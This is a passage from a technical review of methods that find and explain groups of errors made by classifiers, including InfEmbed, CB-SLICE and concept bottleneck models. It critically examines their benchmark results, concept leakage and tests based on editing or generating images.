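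A simplified case shows what makes two errors similar. If the method considers only the output layer's weights and ignores the Hessian, the similarity of two test examples is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where y is the true label written as a vector, p holds the predicted probabilities and x holds the activations just before the output. Take a waterbird with y = (1, 0) that the classifier gives a 10% chance of being a waterbird, so y − p = (0.9, −0.9). For another waterbird with the same wrong prediction, the first factor is 1.62. For a waterbird that the classifier recognises with 90% confidence it is only 0.18, and for a landbird mistaken for a waterbird with 90% confidence it is −1.62. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate different types of error without needing a setting like Domino's γ.

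The second factor, x · x′, compares the full activations, including any part that doesn't affect the prediction. Two errors by model B could therefore count as less similar because their backgrounds differ, even though B ignores the background. At least in this simplified form, InfEmbed still has the problem that activations can encode information the model doesn't use.

#### What the results support

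On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine comparisons:

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

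The large gains on rare slices suggest that a method can get useful information from the failing model even where clustering its activations works badly. But scores are hard to compare across papers. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports a score of 0.525 for Domino on rare slices in photographs, while Wang and colleagues report 0.40, so InfEmbed's lead may depend partly on how each team ran the baseline.

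Wang and colleagues also report a coherence score, on which InfEmbed beats Domino in almost every setting. But K-means minimises this same quantity when it forms InfEmbed's slices, so we would expect InfEmbed to do better whether or not the errors in a slice have a common cause.

On a reduced version of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. However, 15% of InfEmbed's groups matched no weakness, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

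InfEmbed helps users understand a slice by listing its "opponents", the training examples that most increase the total loss on it. In a test on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the method found 25 slices containing 954 images, on which the network was 34.9% accurate. In one slice, the network often mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all showed a clock hand, which Wang and colleagues say resembles a snake.

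The slice of snakes and clocks shows how different "wrong for the same reason" can be from the usual idea of coherence. Most people would reject the slice as a jumble, and Domino would have trouble describing it in one phrase. If the network confuses thin curved objects with clock hands, InfEmbed has found a connection that a search for familiar categories would probably miss.

However, the opponents in the ImageNet study came from the test set. Wang and colleagues say in the main text that they traced the errors to a subset of the training data, but they explain in an appendix that they treated the test images as training images for simplicity. They consider this acceptable because the two sets have similar contents. The network never trained on these images, so they can't have caused its errors and can at most resemble training images that did.

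In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues planted the cause of the failure. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image in the mid-puberty class, then trained a network to estimate bone age from X-rays. The test images had no marks, so they expected the network to fail on that class. In all three runs, the worst slice was mainly mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its top 50 opponents were marked training images.

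This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every mid-puberty training image had the mark and no other training image did. We therefore can't tell from the opponents whether the mark or something else about the class was responsible. It is suggestive that images from the same class made the predictions worse, since we would normally expect them to help. Marking only half of the class would have been a better test, because the researchers could then have checked whether the marked half appeared more often among the opponents.

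#### From training examples to causes

An influence estimate approximates how an error would change if a given example had not been in the training set. Clustering activations doesn't provide this causal information. Influence estimates are especially relevant when the training data are at fault, as in SpotCheck, where the planted weaknesses came from wrong labels. If a slice's opponents are mislabelled, a developer can correct those labels.

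But the answer is only an estimate, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and predicts the effect of retraining without actually retraining the model. Wang and colleagues also simplify H⁻¹, compute it from a subset of the training data and sometimes use only a few layers. For a language model that sorted news articles, they used 590,000 parameters in its top two linear layers. They don't report the direct check, which would be to delete a slice's opponents, retrain the model and count the errors again, along with a control run that deletes the same number of random examples.

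Even a perfect estimate would identify training examples, not the features that mattered in them. Suppose models A and B were trained only on large waterbirds on water and small landbirds on land. The opponents of the missed waterbirds would probably be small landbirds on land for both models. These resemble the missed birds in both size and background, so a user would still have to guess which attribute mattered. If the training set also included a few small landbirds on water, these would be more likely to appear among B's opponents than A's, so the lists could help tell the models apart.

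Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users must still infer which features of the opponents are responsible for the errors. In their news example, the language model had classified all 45 business articles in one slice as world news. The articles mentioned a British grocer, the Nigerian Senate and cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast, and the researchers suggest that the model "perhaps" treats any text with a country name as world news. But the stories also involve a government resolution and a threatened strike, which are common subjects of world news and could also explain the errors. Deleting the country names would have tested the researchers' explanation.

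Sometimes a user can't see what the examples in a slice have in common. When the team ran InfEmbed on a COVID-19 classifier with 107 test X-rays, they noted that a layperson might not be able to tell the three resulting clusters apart. They used the dataset's disease labels to look for differences, so they could only explain the clusters in terms of diseases that someone had recorded.

### Asking people which errors belong together

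Another approach is to have a person help group the errors instead of fully automating the process. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give an example. They asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal was further north, and it answered "Montreal". They wondered whether the model associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could propose a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and a person would confirm that the wrong answer belongs to the same slice. The algorithm then updates its estimate of which errors belong to the slice and chooses another example.

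Zhang and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They represented each comment using either activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few features from a large set. They then trained a small classifier to recognise comments that belong to a slice. They compared several ways of choosing which comment to label next, and choosing those the classifier was least certain about worked best.

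A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments in slices such as "female" and "Christian", which tend to contain telltale words. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder. These are the best results for "disagree":

| Representation | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw activations | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
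| Sparse autoencoder features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The autoencoder features helped the simpler classifier, which reached a slightly higher accuracy with less than a third of the labels. But the best result came from a classifier that used raw activations and only 2% of the 12,504 available labels, although it needed careful tuning. So the study doesn't show a general advantage for sparse features. They might still be easier to interpret than raw activations, but the experiment didn't test this.

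The accuracy in the table measures how well members of slices that people had already defined can be recognised, not whether or why a toxicity classifier fails on them. Llama's activations encode enough information to predict fairly well which comments belong to the "disagree" slice, but this is no evidence that the model would use that information to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic.

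## Do models that predict through named concepts give faithful explanations?

A network's activations can encode attributes that have no effect on its predictions, so grouping examples by activations may suggest the wrong cause. A concept bottleneck model limits this problem by first predicting named concepts, such as "black wing" and "medium size", and then predicting the label from those concepts alone. The background of a photograph can therefore affect the predicted label only by changing at least one concept prediction.

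Konforti and colleagues use this property in CB-SLICE, a slice discovery method they presented at ICML 2026. They argue that its explanations are faithful because they consist of concepts the model uses. This argument is good for the step from concepts to label, which anyone can inspect, but much weaker for the step from image to concepts, because an ordinary neural network performs that step.

### From image to concepts to label

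Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept encoder g turns an image x into predicted concepts ĉ, and the label predictor f turns those into a predicted label ŷ. Training requires images annotated with both labels and concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent* training teaches f to predict labels from the true concepts, while g learns the concepts separately.
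- *Sequential* training starts with g and then trains f on g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) tests bottleneck models on knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The model trained on concepts and species together misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got 3.1% of the concepts wrong. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network.

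A user can also overwrite a predicted concept and run f again. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts per X-ray with the true values, the typical error in the arthritis grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Such edits can also test an explanation. If someone claims that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis had it not judged the joint space too narrow, changing that one value and looking at the new grade shows whether the claim is true.

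Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit shows what affects the model's prediction, not what causes disease in the knee. Correcting the predicted swelling could improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and doesn't cause it. Explaining a model's errors means finding what produced its prediction, so this is the right kind of causation to study.

### How CB-SLICE works

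CB-SLICE starts with a trained concept bottleneck model and a validation set that has both labels and concept annotations. It discards every image the model classified correctly and processes the errors in three steps.

The first step selects "error-prone" concepts. For each misclassified image, it calculates how much the predicted label would be expected to change if someone intervened on concept i:

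ECTPᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

ECTP stands for "expected change in target prediction". ĉᵢ is the probability the encoder gives to the concept, and ŷ is the original set of class probabilities. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. CB-SLICE averages ECTP over the errors in each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

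The second step clusters the errors. It converts each remaining concept probability into a logit, log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and fits a mixture model to the logits. Two small linear classifiers influence the clusters. They receive only the probabilities that an image belongs to each slice, and have to recover the image's true concepts and its predicted concepts. The method minimises

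L = L_mixture + λ · (L_true + L_predicted),

where the last two terms measure how badly these classifiers do. Images therefore tend to end up together if they have the same concepts and the encoder made the same mistakes about them.

The third step chooses keywords for each slice S. It reuses the first formula, but measures the change in slice membership instead of the change in the label:

ECSAᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(P(S | x, cᵢ = 0) ‖ P(S | x)) + ĉᵢ · D(P(S | x, cᵢ = 1) ‖ P(S | x))

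CB-SLICE averages this "expected change in slice assignment" over the members of the slice and returns the concepts with the highest values. Each keyword also includes whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent and whether that was correct. A keyword such as "medium size, wrongly predicted as present" is more informative than a phrase from Domino, which can't distinguish what is in the picture from how the classifier interpreted it.

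### What CB-SLICE found

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets. The table gives their results for Waterbirds and MetaShift. The first number is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the matched slice that belongs to the true group. In MetaShift, most cats appear indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the error slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

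| Data | Network | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | not applicable |
| | Bottleneck, sequential | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| | Bottleneck, joint | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| MetaShift | Ordinary | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | not applicable |
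| | Bottleneck, sequential | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| | Bottleneck, joint | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

CB-SLICE has the highest precision in three of the four bottleneck rows and ties with GEORGE in the fourth. Its lead is much larger on the second measure, especially on Waterbirds.

But the comparison favours CB-SLICE, because it sorts only the errors, while Domino sorts all 3,696 validation images, of which 199 belong to the two true slices. The reported accuracies imply that the joint model made about 95 errors on Waterbirds: 8 landbirds on land, 30 landbirds on water, 16 waterbirds on land and 41 waterbirds on water. These errors could be split by true class, without any concepts or clustering. Landbirds on water would then make up 30 of the 38 landbird errors (79%), and waterbirds on land 16 of the 57 waterbird errors (28%).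 The average is about 0.54, more than twice Domino's 0.24. This is a fairer baseline for CB-SLICE, which still scores higher at 0.76.

The methods also used different numbers of slices on Waterbirds. CB-SLICE used ten and Domino used four, because Konforti and colleagues chose Domino's number with a general measure of how well clusters separate. Since only the best match counts, a method with more slices has more chances of a good match. Dividing 95 errors into ten slices also leaves an average of fewer than ten images per slice, so the "ten most typical members" may be nearly a whole slice.

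#### Wrong concepts and right ones

One of CB-SLICE's slices is the group of landbirds mentioned earlier, which the model took for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". In a similar slice, the model wrongly predicted "medium size", "no black bill" and "no small size" together. Konforti and colleagues report that the probability of a landbird given this combination is about 0, while the probability of a waterbird rises to about 0.15. With only two classes, those probabilities would have to add up to 1, so the figures can't both be what they are described as. They may instead be the share of each class that shows the combination.

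For this second group, Bias-to-Text and Domino gave descriptions of the background, such as "beach" and "ocean". Konforti and colleagues had built Domino's phrase list from CB-SLICE's concept names, so the list also included phrases about size.

Other slices have no wrong concepts among their keywords. In MNIST-Sum, where a network adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, one slice consists of pairs of twos. The encoder recognised both digits, but the label predictor gave their sum as 5. The training set had only 25 such pairs among 3,775 images, and Konforti and colleagues conclude that the label predictor had too few examples to learn from.

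This finding contradicts the method's "key insight" that "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". Here the concept predictions were right and the fault was in the label predictor. The finding is also one of the method's most useful results, because a developer who sees it knows that better digit recognition won't help.

The paper does not go this far, but the failure must come from training, because the label predictor is a single linear layer and a linear layer can add digits. If the layer gives each possible sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the two digits, the correct sum always scores highest. For two twos, 4 scores 16, while 3 and 5 each score 15.

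The pairs of ones support an even firmer conclusion, that the absence of red is a cause of the errors. Most of these pairs are red, and "red" is on the concept list. Both bottleneck models classified every red pair correctly and every other pair of ones wrongly. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no values for nine concepts, so when the encoder identifies both digits correctly, a red pair and an uncoloured pair differ in one input. Switching that input from "not red" to "red" must therefore change the answer from wrong to right.

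This kind of deduction requires a label predictor with a short list of inputs that we know exactly, so no slice description from CLIP could support it.

### Do the keywords explain the errors?

The deduction about red pairs used the model's predictions and didn't need CB-SLICE's keywords. To show that the keywords are faithful in general, Konforti and colleagues present selected examples. Their selection score favours slices whose members share a wrong label and lie close together. They don't evaluate the keywords across all slices.

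The examples also make some of the competing descriptions look worse than they might have otherwise. For CelebA, Konforti and colleagues wrote the phrases for Domino to rank in male and female versions, such as "a photo of a male with blonde hair". Its top-ranked phrase would therefore have named a sex in every case, including for the women whom the classifier mistook for men.

#### Keywords describe the cluster

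ECSA measures whether changing a concept would move an image out of its slice, and its formula does not include the label predictor. A concept can therefore become a keyword because it separates one cluster of errors from another, even if changing it would not change the predicted label. For example, "lake" might separate two groups of landbirds that the model misclassified because of their predicted size.

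The first step offers some protection because it keeps only concepts that should affect the label. But it keeps up to ten concepts per class, and MNIST-Sum has only nine, so it removes none there. If two MNIST-Sum models had the same concept encoder but different label predictors, and got the same images wrong, CB-SLICE would give both the same slices and keywords, apart from random variation in the clustering. The same problem arose with models A and B, but here it concerns one part of the model, the label predictor. It matters most for slices whose concepts are all correct, because the label predictor causes the errors in those slices.

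A direct test would replace the keywords' wrong values with the true ones and count how many errors disappear. A concept bottleneck makes this easy, and the validation set already contains the true values, but Konforti and colleagues don't report such a count. For the landbirds, the test would show whether correcting "medium size" changes the answer to "landbird" or whether the water in the background is enough to keep it wrong.

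*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related test for predictions in general. The researchers kept only the five concepts that contributed most to each prediction on the bird photographs, and accuracy stayed at 76.46%, the same as with all the concepts. They also checked whether removing the most important concepts harmed predictions more than removing random ones. These tests measure whether the named concepts affect the output, and researchers could apply them to CB-SLICE's errors.

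#### Confident mistakes get low scores

Shin, Jo and colleagues introduced the ECTP score in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) to decide which concepts an expert should check first when the true values are unknown. If the encoder predicts a concept with 99% confidence, the prediction is probably right, so the expert should check less certain concepts first. The formula therefore weights each possible change by the probability the encoder assigns to it.

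In CB-SLICE, this weighting can hide the cause of an error. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the label predictor receives hard concepts, meaning that the model rounds each probability to yes or no. The encoder wrongly says "medium size", and the label predictor gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.8 and "landbird" 0.2. Correcting the size would change these to 0.3 and 0.7, so the correction repairs the error. The divergence is

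D = 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

Setting the concept to "yes" changes nothing, because the model had already rounded it to yes. Only the other term remains:

ECTP = (1 − ĉ) · 0.58

| Encoder's probability for the wrong concept | ECTP | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.23 | Repairs the error |
| 0.90 | 0.058 | Repairs the error |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | Repairs the error |

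The wrong concept has the same effect on the label in every row, but its score falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last. A concept that the encoder predicted *correctly* with a probability of 0.6 could easily score higher than the confident mistake that caused the error. ECSA uses the same weights, so it also gives little weight to reversing a confident prediction.

How often this matters depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. CB-SLICE does find some confident mistakes. In one slice, the encoder predicts that a 3 on the right is a 2 and is confident that it is not a 3. But this example comes from MNIST-Sum, where the first step keeps every concept. On Waterbirds, which has 116 concepts, the first step keeps only ten per class, so it may leave out a concept that the encoder gets confidently wrong.

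The weighting is also unnecessary, because CB-SLICE has the true concepts for every validation image and uses them in its second step. It could measure how far the prediction moves when a concept is set to its true value, which would give zero for every correctly predicted concept and full weight to every mistake. Shin and colleagues tested a simpler rule that compares predicted concepts with their true values and corrects the largest errors first. It reduced label errors exceptionally well on all their datasets. They could treat it only as a benchmark because the true values are unknown when a model is in use, but those values are available when debugging on annotated data.

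### What causes the wrong concept?

If correcting "medium size" repaired the landbird errors, we would know that the size prediction caused the wrong labels, but not why the encoder got the size wrong.

The background is a likely cause. A bird's size is hard to judge from a photograph, so the encoder has to use indirect clues. In the training data, medium-sized birds are mostly waterbirds, and 95% of waterbirds appear on water, which makes water a good clue to medium size. If the encoder learned to use this clue, it could predict "medium-sized" for a small landbird in front of a lake. CB-SLICE's keyword would then be accurate about the label predictor, but a description such as "ocean" would be closer to the image feature that started the error.

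Konforti and colleagues point out that the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't determine the failure. But the lake might still raise the predicted probability of "medium size" for every bird in front of it and push only the borderline cases over the threshold. Pasting the same landbirds onto forest backgrounds would show whether the lake changes the size prediction.

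Koh and colleagues provide some evidence that backgrounds affect concept predictions. They trained models on birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with a different kind of background for each species, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, so the concepts helped. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of the 112 concepts wrong, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3%, or fewer than four per bird, in the original photographs. The cut-out images may be harder for other reasons, so the shuffled backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

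*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) studies whether a concept prediction depends only on the part of the image where the concept appears. Changing a bird's feet in the image, for example, should not change the prediction of its wing colour. The paper found that encoders can use features outside the relevant region even in datasets without shortcuts. High concept accuracy does not rule this out, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes, citing work from 2021. An encoder that infers a bird's size from the presence of water will be right about most birds as long as size and water are correlated.

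### Concept leakage

A concept prediction can also carry information unrelated to the named concept. Researchers call this leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of models trained on annotated concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using two concepts chosen to be useless. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder to predict "is a four" and "is a five", so the true answer was always no. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two predictions. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

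The label predictor got this information from the encoder's probabilities. The encoder might give one digit a 2% chance of being a four and another a 0.1% chance, depending on how far each lies from its learned boundary. These small differences carry information about the digit's shape, and the label predictor learned to use them. Someone relying on the model's design to explain its decisions would wrongly conclude that it tells whether a digit is odd by checking whether it is a four.

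*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

For the digits, this gives 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. Other researchers compare how much information the predicted and true concepts carry about the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses this approach on several designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A low score does not guarantee a faithful explanation. An energy-based design scored close to zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

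Checking concept accuracy doesn't detect leakage either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that leakage damages how models use concepts far more than how they detect them. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concludes that most bottleneck designs do not ensure faithful explanations, because the model may detect concepts wrongly or encode other information in them.

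#### Do hard concepts solve it?

To prevent leakage, Konforti and colleagues round the concepts to yes or no before passing them to the label predictor. This removes the small differences in probability that Mahinpei and colleagues exploited. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high when the predictor received probabilities and fell to about 50% when it received rounded concepts, as it should.

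Researchers disagree about whether rounding is a complete solution. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that hard bottlenecks by definition cannot leak, provided the encoder learns the concepts separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues reported that hard concepts can carry more information than intended. They drew random boundaries through a set of digit images, and each concept recorded which side of one boundary an image was on. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, a label predictor told odd from even digits with 78% accuracy using hard values and 92% using probabilities.

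This disagreement is partly about definitions. The *true* answers to 100 arbitrary questions about an image reveal a lot about it, so the model could reach 78% using only the true concept values. The result does show that a concept can be useful to a model without meaning anything to a person.

But a hard concept can leak even in the stricter sense. Imagine that half of all waterbirds and half of all landbirds are medium-sized and the rest are small, so that knowing a bird's true size doesn't help predict its class. The encoder's only mistake is to label one in ten small birds on water as medium-sized. Since 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, it will label about 54.8% of waterbirds and 50.3% of landbirds as medium-sized. The predicted size now carries a little information about the class, and that information comes from the background. Rounding limits each concept to yes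 or no, but it doesn't control what determines the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore describes rounding as an ad hoc restriction on information.

Joint training makes the problem more likely because the encoder is trained partly on the label loss, and adjusting a concept to help the label predictor can lower that loss. The argument in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* doesn't cover joint training. CB-SLICE got its best scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift with jointly trained models.

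### Missing and mistaken concepts

CB-SLICE can describe a failure only with concepts on its list. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues added four types of background to 112 concepts about birds. Without the background concepts, water could have affected the label only by changing the model's predictions of the bird concepts, and every keyword would have been about birds. In a dataset with an unknown flaw, nobody would know which concept to add.

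When a concept is missing, a model may encode information about it in the concepts it does have, as Mahinpei and colleagues show with a toy task. The label is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but they gave the bottleneck only two of the three as concepts. The true values of those two allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the label when they agree and leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they don't. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% by encoding information about the third number in the other two concepts. That model represented concepts as probabilities. A hard bottleneck has less room for extra information, so it is more likely to make errors instead. When Shin and colleagues hid half the concepts in a synthetic dataset, about 13% of the predictions stayed wrong even after they had corrected every remaining concept.

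The annotations can also be wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that even moderate noise in the concept labels significantly reduced accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or incomplete concepts may make CB-SLICE less effective. CB-SLICE also uses the annotations to decide which concept predictions were mistakes, so a wrong annotation can make it count a correct prediction as a mistake or miss a real one.

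The original annotations of the bird concepts were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the dataset, though a few have white ones. A model that correctly predicts white underparts for one of these birds is marked wrong. Konforti and colleagues say they follow the same preprocessing, so some of the "mispredicted" concepts in their Waterbirds slices may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

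For MetaShift, Konforti and colleagues used CLIP rather than human annotators to label the concepts in each image. They criticise other methods because an auxiliary model's biases can affect the descriptions, but their own concepts are defined by an auxiliary model's labels. The bottleneck learns to reproduce CLIP's labels, so if CLIP tends to confuse rugs with grass, a keyword about grass can also refer to rugs. Unlike Domino's phrases, the concepts are part of how the model makes its predictions, but their names may be wrong.

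### Explaining a different model

A developer who wants to know why an ordinary classifier fails can't apply CB-SLICE to it. They have to train a concept bottleneck model on the same data and study its errors instead. On Waterbirds, the two kinds of model fail at different rates:

| Network | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2% | 75.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 81.9% | 47.7% |
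| Bottleneck, joint | 80.6% | 63.6% |

Of the 44 waterbirds on land, the ordinary network misclassified 11, the joint model 16 and the sequential model 23. The ordinary network therefore correctly classified at least 12 of the birds that the sequential model got wrong, and an explanation of those 12 errors cannot apply to a network that didn't make them. The gap is larger for outdoor cats in MetaShift, which the ordinary network classified with 68% accuracy and the joint model with 38%.

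Konforti and colleagues reply that researchers increasingly train separate models to analyse datasets and failures, as *FACTS* does when it amplifies a network's biases. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find flaws in the data. If 56 waterbirds on land are too few for one network, they may well be too few for another. But researchers who rely on this defence can no longer claim to explain the model that a developer intends to use.

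A concept bottleneck can also be built on top of an existing network. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that convert one layer of a trained network into a concept layer, using relatively few images labeled with concepts. This avoids training from scratch and keeps much of the original computation.

The conversion can work only if the original network represents the concepts well enough for them to be read out. Koh and colleagues tested this on an ordinary bird classifier by fitting linear probes, simple models that predict each concept from the network's activations. The probes got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% for a sequential bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe would not show that the network uses the concept.

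The converted model may then predict labels through "medium size" even though the original never did. It could agree with the original on most images and still fail for different reasons than the original does, which is Rudin's objection to models that imitate a black box. A developer would at least have to check that the converted model makes the same individual errors, including those on the 11 waterbirds on land that the ordinary network missed. They would also have to change the size information inside the original network and see whether its answers change as the converted model's do.

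## Which tests work by changing the inputs or the data?

Researchers can test many explanations without access to a model's internal values, by changing the images it receives or the data it learns from. They can collect new images that fit a description, edit the described attribute, plant a cause of failure and see whether a method finds it, or retrain the model on images that should fix the problem. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

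### Collecting new images that fit the description

In a fresh-sample test, a researcher collects images that the slice discovery method has not used, keeps every image that fits the description, and measures the performance gap. Johnson and colleagues did this for their participants' hypotheses. If the gap is below the chosen threshold, the researcher has found no special weakness on that group for the description to explain.

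The researcher has to select the images without looking at the model's predictions, to avoid a false gap like the one in the earlier zebra example. The sample also has to be large enough. With 15 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a measured gap of 20 points could be due to chance.

A description can pass this test and still name the wrong cause. Of the two invented classifiers, model A calls a bird a waterbird if it is on water, and model B does so if it is large. Suppose a slice discovery method describes the errors of both as "waterbirds on land", and a researcher photographs 40 more waterbirds on land. If all 40 are small, both models get every photograph wrong, so the description passes for both, even though model B ignores the background.

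Including some large birds in the new photographs may not be enough for the test to reject the wrong explanation of Model B's errors. Both models classified 80% of the waterbirds in the original test set correctly, so with a threshold of 20 points, the test rejects "on land" only if accuracy on the new photographs reaches 60%. Model B classifies large birds correctly, so at least 24 of the 40 would have to be large.

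It is more informative to collect every combination of the two attributes:

| New waterbirds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on water | Right | Right |
| Large, on land | Wrong | Right |
| Small, on water | Right | Wrong |
| Small, on land | Wrong | Wrong |

The two middle rows distinguish the models. But the researcher must already suspect that size matters and find enough photographs of the unusual combinations. Small waterbirds on water may also belong to different species from those on land, or appear further from the camera.

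### Generating images from the description

Unusual combinations are often easier to generate than to photograph. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used generated images to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They generated generic pictures of a class, such as flies, and used a captioning model to describe the ones the classifier got wrong. They then generated new pictures from each caption and checked whether the classifier failed on these more often. They also tried each sentence of the caption separately and dropped adjectives, which reduced a long description of one fly to "it is on a flower".

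The table shows how the error rates changed when they added the shortened description to the generic prompt.

| Class and wrong answer | Added description | Any serious error | This wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, called a bee | It is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, called a chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

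The flower made the bee error about 500 times as common, but it was not enough to cause the error by itself, since the error still occurred in less than 1% of the pictures.

The same pattern appeared with another image generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier mistook none of 30 generic flies for bees, but it mistook 9 of 30 flies on flowers for bees. With real photographs from Google, bee errors rose from 0 to 2 out of 30 for flies on flowers, and fence errors rose from 0 to 4 out of 30 for crayfish in nets. Both increases are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.49 and 0.11), so the evidence from real photographs is weak.

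Wiles and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on cues such as the flower. However, adding "on a flower" to the prompt may also change the kind of fly the generator draws. Many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which look like bees, and a generator trained on photographs may reproduce them. Real photographs of flies on flowers have the same problem. A researcher would have to remove the flower and leave the fly unchanged to tell whether the flower or the fly's appearance causes the error.

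A description can also pass when a better one exists. The automatic search found that a green background made the snow leopard error more common, but when the researchers tried a Persian cat walking in the snow, the error was five times as common as with the green background (0.016%). Comparing a description only with generic pictures would not have revealed this, so rival descriptions are worth testing too.

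Generated pictures may not resemble the images a model will receive in use. The classifier failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set but only 0.48% of the generated ones, perhaps because the generator tends to produce typical views. The generator also made about 9% of its crayfish blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature.

### Editing only the named attribute

The edited-input test changes only the attribute named in the explanation in the original image. If the attribute caused the error, the error should disappear. An error that remains after a successful edit is evidence against the explanation, at least as a complete account.

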